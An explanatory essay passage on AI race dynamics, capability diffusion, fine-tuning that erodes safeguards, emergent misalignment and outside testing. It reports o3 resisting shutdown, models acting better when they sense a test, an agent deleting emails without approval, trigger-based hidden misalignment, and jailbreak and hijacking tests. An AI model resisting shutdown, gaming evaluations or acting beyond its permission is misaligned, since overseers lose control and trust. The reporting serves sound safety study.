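The number of laboratories also affects whether one cautious laboratory can persuade the rest to slow down. In Gan's model, with N laboratories, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would have without it. With two laboratories, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five, more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller than that, rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors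 are more hopeful and expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so.

### What competitors know about each other

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance is always safest. They call this an information hazard because true information makes everyone worse off. Teams' knowledge of their rivals can increase or reduce the danger. In the table, public information is safer than private information at μ = 1 and more dangerous at μ = 4.

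These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study races between two competitors in which a small lead only improves the odds. Competitors then cut more corners if they learn that they are close, and fewer if they learn that they are far apart. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, the caution gained when competitors learn they are far apart is the stronger effect, so it is safer for everyone to know where they stand.

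In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's system can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more compared with the winner's. One reason is that each competitor bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so it is tempted to leave the effort to the rival.

It may also matter whether competitors can see each other *stop*. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to introduce a model of two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. The danger at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology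 and ends when both firms have stopped.

If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. A firm at that limit knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too. If each firm detects the other's stopping slowly enough, stopping first achieves little, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection prevents this, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both go somewhat too far.

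The result for perfect visibility also holds for more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh then add mistrust to a two-firm version of the model. If each firm has too little confidence that the other would ever stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more firms, each would presumably need to watch and trust more rivals.

However, inspection may not help at every stage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying each other's research slows competitors during development but makes the final stage less stable.

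Publishing results also informs rivals. Bostrom expected published algorithms to keep more developers close behind the leader and so make the race tighter. Gan finds the opposite in an ideal case where every laboratory immediately publishes every finding about capabilities. No laboratory can get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry, and they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. But if laboratories publish late or withhold some research, they have a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could read the published work. AI companies publish selectively, which is closer to the situation that worried Bostrom.

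### One reckless competitor

In the models discussed so far, competitors work out their best response to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whatever has worked well for others. Some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

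Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and that the prize for finishing is large compared with any income along the way. Two unsafe developers racing each other collect their prizes 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but lose everything if there is a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better if they are all safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers learn to be unsafe even though they would be better off if they were all safe.

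With more developers in each race, this zone grows until safe behaviour no longer prevails at any level of risk. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the unsafe developer can do harm without holding a mistaken belief.

The result changes if the prize is a long way off. Developers then depend on the income they earn along the way, which favours safe behaviour. When the risk is low, they can even be too careful, because society would benefit from faster progress.

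### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead when the race ended won the prize but could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often that player had chosen Unsafe. For players who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their experimental group.

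Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

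The experiment supports one step of the argument, that people become less careful when a rival does. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether adding a third or fourth would make people even less careful.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did vary the number of players, but they used seven language models instead of people. The models ran races with two to five competitors, using the same steps, prize and setback risk. Some models also received descriptions of the executive they were playing, such as one who believed that firms do better through mutual restraint. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of competitors, and the pattern differed from model to model.

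This is weak evidence against the theory, because it is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues first tested them with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models that did well on the rules could still make mistakes about the state of the race or the payoffs. Some choices also changed when the researchers relabelled the options without changing the game. They call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

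### Does the winner take everything?

Many of these models reward whoever finishes first, but firms may race even without a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning money from the technology they have built, yet they can still race until disaster if detection is slow. Gan's calculation with a smaller κ shows that the danger falls when the prize depends less on speed.

How long a lead in AI would last is uncertain. RAND, an American research institute, modeled two competing economies to find out when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. It warns against both overreacting to short-lived leads and underestimating the conditions in which an early advantage becomes permanent. Firms could reduce the stakes themselves by agreeing to a windfall clause, which commits them to sharing enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*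 combines such a clause with a race model and finds that firms develop AI more safely when losing the race would hurt them less, which corresponds to a lower e in the first model.

Going first can also be a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it and decide later. A firm that releases early gains a larger share of the market, but its release also shows its rival whether the system is safe, without the rival having to take the risk. If private testing is imprecise, each firm may wait for the other to release first, and AI may arrive later than it would if they cooperated. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, until the danger is so high that even cooperating firms would not release.

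In the same model, Choi and colleagues find that similar technology makes a premature release more likely, which complicates the earlier point that projects with similar methods make fewer separate mistakes. A firm gains most from releasing early if its rival's system also turns out to be safe, because it then has an advantage over a real competitor. The more similar the two systems are, the more likely both are safe if one is.

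### Does safety always cost speed?

In most race models, a team can take more precautions only by slowing down, but in practice some safety work also improves the product. A company whose model invents facts or ignores instructions will lose customers to a more reliable competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. For these accidents, more competitors could make companies more careful, the opposite of what the race models predict.

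It does not expect the same for rare catastrophes, which it argues AI companies are neglecting. As evidence, it cites a growing number of reports that leading firms are rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can compare how often two models make mistakes, but they can't easily compare the chances of a disaster that has never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that competition did not stop the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms, although it considers that market healthy. Users could experience those algorithms for themselves, yet companies still gained by giving them something harmful.

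Money also can't fully make up for lost research time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race shortens the time researchers have to study AI systems at each level of capability before the next arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result.

Companies that compete to appear safe have the most reason to spend on measures that outsiders can check. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no limit on the speed of development. To see what such measures might achieve, Gan has all three laboratories in the model devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories kept their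 old speed, but they respond to the extra safety by putting all their remaining computing power into the race.

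## What can inexperienced developers build, and how safely do they build it?

In the race models, developers know what the precautions are and decide whether to take them. An inexperienced developer can also make a system dangerous by accident, for example by retraining a model in a way that weakens its refusals. The damage such a mistake can do depends on how capable the system is. Small groups can't afford to train a frontier model, but a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, and people who start from published weights don't pay for the original training.

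### The falling cost of a given capability

Training a model to the same level of performance gets cheaper each year because chips carry out more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends in a simple model, in which spending determines the number of calculations and that number determines performance. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified images with 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5, an almost fourfold drop each year.

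How soon a small group can afford a large training run depends heavily on how fast the cost falls. Suppose a run costs $100 million today and the group can spend $10,000. The cost has to fall 10,000-fold, which takes log 10,000 / log r years if it falls r-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 |
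| 60-fold | 2.2 |

Estimates of the real rate cover this whole range. The best-known estimate is that the compute (the number of calculations used in training) needed for a given capability fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, but it leaves out the later stages of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI, includes those stages and covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights for each level falls 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

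Anson Ho, who worked on the threefold estimate, now guesses that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. These figures also leave out cheaper chips. Pilz and his co-authors report that the calculations per dollar of AI chips double about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold yearly fall in compute would mean a 14-fold yearly fall in cost.

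Small groups may benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger, one of which was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho cites experiments in which a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. The 2025 paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so its conclusion is tentative. Other savings come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. This can be very cheap, but someone else must already have built the larger model.

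OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on a general index of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Training it was still expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, and at the same price per calculation, Kimi K2.5 would have cost up to $28 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, but not to an amount a hobbyist could afford.

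### How far open weights trail the frontier

Most people with little experience therefore modify an existing model. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Developers don't need a data centre to run these models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

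Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. To compare models that took different tests, it uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They assume that the score of model m on test b is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The method reduces each model to a single number, which hides some differences. Anthropic's models, for instance, did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images.

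Open models may lag by more than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. That would make the lag about seven or eight months. But the private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

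Governments have paid most attention to hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for leading open-weight models through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

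### Do the leaders meet each danger first?

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the spread of capabilities is less alarming than it looks, because the savings that let small groups catch up (the access effect) also help the leaders move ahead (the performance effect). Suppose that models above a certain level can find serious flaws in software. The largest spenders reach that level first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the leaders have more capable models, which they can use to find and repair the flaws.

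The length of the warning depends on the gap in spending as well as how fast costs fall. If costs fall tenfold a year, a group with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability one year later, and a group with a ten-thousandth reaches it after four. When a company publishes the weights of a model close to the frontier, everybody has comparable capability within months.

Astral Codex Ten explains its neutral position on open weights by arguing that if the closed models are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, the leading developers will have about six months to raise the alarm and prepare. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time for network defenders to prepare.

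The argument works only if the leaders notice the danger. Pilz and his co-authors concede that without rigorous testing, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until a model is widely used. Spies could also steal the weights before anyone had prepared. Some abilities don't need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

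Even a timely warning helps only if people can act on it. A company can repair its software in six months, but a better protein model might not produce a cure for a poison that a weaker model helped to design. If the new ability lets a system evade human control, the leader's own system may cause the first disaster. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that somebody can discover safely and then defend against.

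### What AI assistants can do for a novice

A group that can afford the computing still needs people who know how to use it, and AI assistants are beginning to provide that expertise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

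Two case studies provide limited evidence, but they suggest that an assistant can build models it can't yet reliably evaluate. This would be a problem for novices, because a badly designed safety test may report no problems with an unsafe model, without the kind of error message that appears when a program fails to run. Someone who relies on an assistant for both building and testing could end up with a working model and wrongly believe it is safe.

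The substitution can go much further when success is easy to check, as in hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

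### Losing safeguards by accident

Late in a model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and helpful answers of the kind a business might use, then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

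After training on one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 32% of the requests, up from about 6%. For Llama 2, the figure rose from under 1% to 16%. Removing the safeguards deliberately was much easier. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the requests.

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and the extent of the damage depends on details that a novice would have no reason to check. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson searched harmless datasets for the examples that most resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. A Llama 2 model trained on 100 of these examples complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% when the examples were chosen at random from the same data. Many of the damaging examples were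 lists or mathematics questions, so checking the data for offensive material would not have caught them.

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes will probably test whether the model summarises notes well. The hospital may not think to check whether the model still refuses to give instructions for making a weapon, which is the sort of test that would reveal the problem. Qi and colleagues found that mixing examples of refusals into the training data reduced the damage but did not fully repair it. These experiments used models now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

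How much this matters depends on who can use the model. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is easier to misuse, but it hasn't acquired harmful aims. If only the hospital's staff can use it, it may do little harm. If the hospital publishes it, anyone looking for a model without safeguards can download it, though they could also have removed the safeguards themselves for less than a dollar.

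### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves towards people who ask it nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples contained anything about ethics, politics or AI.

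The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders as dinner guests, or advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

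The researchers then changed the training data to find out why. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, as did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples said it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. The affected model also still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model that had merely lost its refusals.

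The problem can also be hidden. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a certain trigger, it gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

Later studies found the effect in other models and with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to patterns inside the model that also respond to morally dubious characters in its training text.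 They restored normal behaviour by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strength of the effect varies from one question to another. The original model's internal activity as it reads a question can help predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer will be. The researchers also varied the pace of training, but found no strong examples of models that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. If this holds more widely, a developer with bad data can't easily avoid the problem by adjusting the training settings.

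The problem is easy to miss because it appears in only some answers. If a model gives a misaligned answer 6% of the time, a developer who asks it ten varied questions has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With fifty questions, the chance falls to about 5%. Asking more questions takes little effort, but the developer has to know to do it.

These experiments come closest to showing that someone could build a "psychopathic" system by accident, in the loose sense of a capable system that gives people's interests no weight. The resemblance is limited because the models behaved normally most of the time and didn't pursue any steady aim. The researchers also filled their datasets with bad examples, whereas a careless company would more likely have a mixture of good and bad. The experiments show that a narrow mistake can have broad effects, but not how often this happens among the hundreds of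 thousands of modified models in circulation.

### How the companies compare

Safety practice varies widely among companies that train their own models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade the largest developers on matters such as risk assessment, planning and openness about safety. In the December 2025 edition, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

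The grades don't follow experience in any simple way. Anthropic dates from 2021 and Meta's AI laboratory from 2013, yet Anthropic did much better. The grades don't follow money either, since Meta and Alibaba are among the richest companies on the list. Part of the difference comes from disclosure, because the experts can grade only what they can find out. A company that takes precautions without describing them will look careless. The July 2025 edition cautioned that publishing safety policies is less customary among Chinese companies, which face more regulation from their government.

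Tests of the models avoid some of this problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests it was given, even when testers used well-known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused when they asked it to develop attacks step by step, without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

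The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused such tasks but usually complied when asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

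These results exaggerate the difference in how carefully the companies trained their models. CAISI tested the American models with their public filters, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its website. The comparison is still fair as a measure of risk to the world, because anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without filters.

GLM-5.2 did much better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to follow. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models, but not as long as the American models. A company that can protect its model against hijacking presumably has the skill to train it to refuse more. One explanation for why it hasn't is that hijacking harms the customer,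 who may then choose another product, while help with an attack mostly harms somebody else.

### A popular agent from a single developer

Companies like Z.ai have hundreds of staff, but OpenClaw is an example of what one person can release. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, when the software had a different name. OpenClaw connects a language model of the user's choice to the user's own computer, where it can read email, send messages, open files and run commands. Early in 2026 it became one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

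Security researchers soon found serious problems. One flaw let an attacker take over a user's agent if the user clicked a malicious link, and Steinberger's project fixed it at the end of January. Users could also install add-ons from a public library that did little to check uploads. The firm Koi Security examined 2,857 of these add-ons and found that 341 were malicious, many of which tried to steal passwords or cryptocurrency.

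One well-known failure involved no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She thought the agent had lost her instruction when it shortened a long record of its work to save space.

Steinberger was an experienced developer who had founded and run a successful software company. But a single developer can't review thousands of add-ons or investigate every report of a flaw while the number of users grows so quickly. He also didn't train the models, so better training by a large laboratory might have prevented some of the mistakes. Yue's experience also makes it hard to blame ignorant users. The project seems to have needed staff, time and a slower release more than skill. OpenAI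 hired Steinberger in mid-February 2026.

Well-funded newcomers have had failures too. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's two-year-old company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an update that, among other things, instructed Grok to say what it thought without fear of offending people, and removed the instructions after 16 hours. In January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek was becoming famous, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' conversations. DeepSeek's mistake looks like ordinary inexperience with running a popular service, whereas the Grok failure began with a choice about how the product should behave.

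### Is inexperience the cause?

Nobody appears to have compared the safety of systems built by developers who have the same model, money and incentives and differ only in experience. Comparisons between companies mix these factors, and some of the evidence suggests that weak safety has causes other than inexperience. Z.ai has released language models since 2021, and its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026, yet it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Far.ai, a safety non-profit, found hundreds of ways to get round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wealthy companies with closed models therefore also leave large gaps, although they can repair them after release.

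The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that a lack of knowledge can do harm by itself, because the failures happened without any competitor or need for profit. But experience wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. Experts surveyed before the first paper on emergent misalignment appeared considered the result highly unexpected. Now anyone who has read about the effect, including a beginner, can check for it. Experienced teams have to check as well, because researchers at Anthropic reported a related effect in late 2025 in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then also began to deceive and to sabotage safety research.

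If developers mainly lack information, it is easy to supply. Companies that sell fine-tuning could test every modified model before returning it, and websites that distribute open models could test the popular ones. AI Frontiers argues more broadly for sharing the work, since those who put a model into a product can filter requests, and suppliers of dangerous materials can check their customers. Other people's experience would then protect beginners. These measures wouldn't stop anyone who removes the safeguards on purpose, and they would do little about a company that knows the risks and has decided that safety work doesn't pay.

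## Do more people find more of the flaws?

A flaw does little harm if somebody finds and reports it early. The best-known argument for letting more people look is Linus's law, which the programmer Eric Raymond stated as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It is named after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. A bug that baffles the people who wrote a program may be obvious to someone who works differently.

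The argument that more people find more flaws seems to suit AI well, because no single team can think of every test a model needs. AI Frontiers argues that the people who use a model in hospitals or law firms know best what it needs to do there. Outsiders also have less to lose from a delayed release, while a company's testers work for the people who set the launch date. In ordinary software, 2,193 people and organisations reported 4,756 security flaws in four large open-source projects, including Linux.

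### What outsiders have found

Some flaws can be found with access that any customer can buy. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then ran their own version and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions said clearly that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task. They concluded that the models had been confused about priorities and had no drive to survive. Palisade later reported that some models resisted under clearer instructions too. The exchange shows that having many checkers also helps because they can correct each other's false alarms.

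Other discoveries require access to a model's weights. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Normally 19% of its programs had serious flaws, but this rose to 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights on its own computers, so it knew the effect came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. It thought the cause was more likely an accident of training than deliberate sabotage.

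Outside researchers would sometimes need the developer's help even if they had the weights. OpenAI hides most of its models' step-by-step reasoning from customers, but it let Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, read it for a joint study in September 2025. OpenAI had trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the reasoning showed that the models sometimes identified the situation as a test and behaved better because of it, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Someone who could see only the final answers would probably have missed this problem.

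Publishing weights is therefore one of several ways to give outsiders access, with the advantage that the developer can't take that access away later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that companies often withdraw old versions of closed models, after which nobody can repeat the research done on them.

### How many people do the checking?

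Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. In 2022 the total was about 400. Many of the technical researchers work for the companies whose models they study, so the number of independent checkers is smaller.

Nobody keeps a register of everyone who works on AI, but in 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that there were 100,000 machine-learning researchers in the world. If that figure still held, there would be about 170 of them for each technical safety researcher. Both headcounts are rough and depend on definitions. For example, an engineer who makes a model more reliable may not count as a safety researcher.

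The ratio can matter more than the total because builders keep adding things to check. Suppose there are B builders who each add b hidden flaws a year, and C checkers who each find a share h of the flaws that are still hidden. The number of hidden flaws settles where the checkers find as many as the builders add, which is at

bB/(hC)

If each builder adds one flaw a year and each checker finds 2% of the remaining flaws a year, the number of hidden flaws settles at 500 with 100 builders and 10 checkers. Doubling both groups leaves the number at 500, but doubling only the builders raises it to 1,000.

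This model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a few checkers can serve a large field. A researcher who publishes a good test helps every developer who uses it, and similar AI systems often share the same flaws. But a campaign that attracts more people to AI in roughly today's proportions would add far more builders than checkers.

### Files with many authors

Software engineers can test Linus's law because their projects record who changed each file and where people later found flaws. Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the kernel, or core, of a version of Linux sold by Red Hat. They mapped who worked with whom by linking developers who had changed the same files, then compared the map with the kernel's known security vulnerabilities.

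Meneely and Williams found that Linux files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Vulnerabilities were also more common in files where otherwise separate groups of developers had worked. They took the second result as support for Linus's law, reasoning that such groups don't benefit from each other's knowledge. The first result looks more like evidence that having too many developers work on a file adds flaws. Their 2010 follow-up added the programming language PHP, the network tool Wireshark and 18 more months of Linux vulnerabilities, and again found links between developers' activity and security flaws.

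Important and complicated files attract more developers and more people looking for flaws, so the figure of 16 doesn't mean that adding a ninth developer makes a file dangerous.

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) deals with part of this problem, using Microsoft's data on the compiled components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. It classes a contributor to a component as "minor" if they made less than 5% of the changes to it, and as "major" otherwise. Wilson's (2011) review of the study reproduces its correlations with the number of failures before and after release. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

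| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Number of major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Share of changes by the top contributor | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the component | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The last column is weak because many Windows 7 components had no reported failures yet. In the others, the number of minor contributors is related to failures about as closely as size is, or more closely. The number of major contributors has a much weaker relationship with failures, and in Windows 7 that relationship is negative. Components with more minor contributors still failed more often after Bird and colleagues allowed for size, complexity and the amount of recent change. Many of the minor contributors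 were experienced in another component that depended on the one they were changing, so they were not necessarily beginners.

This apparently strong evidence against letting casual contributors in may not apply outside companies like Microsoft. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects. Depending on the measure, fewer than half of the projects or none showed a significant relationship, and module size mattered much more. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Vista with the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, and found that the strength of the effect depended on how a project organised its work.

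Counting how many people worked on a file also doesn't show which of them made a mistake. *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2011) traced the lines that programmers later had to repair in several open-source projects. Those lines were more often the work of a single author than of several. An author's experience with that particular file mattered more than general experience. Someone working alone on an unfamiliar file, even a veteran programmer, therefore seems to be a greater risk than a large group. Bird and colleagues similarly advise companies to review minor contributors' changes more closely and to have those contributors consult someone who knows the component.

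### Code that few people read

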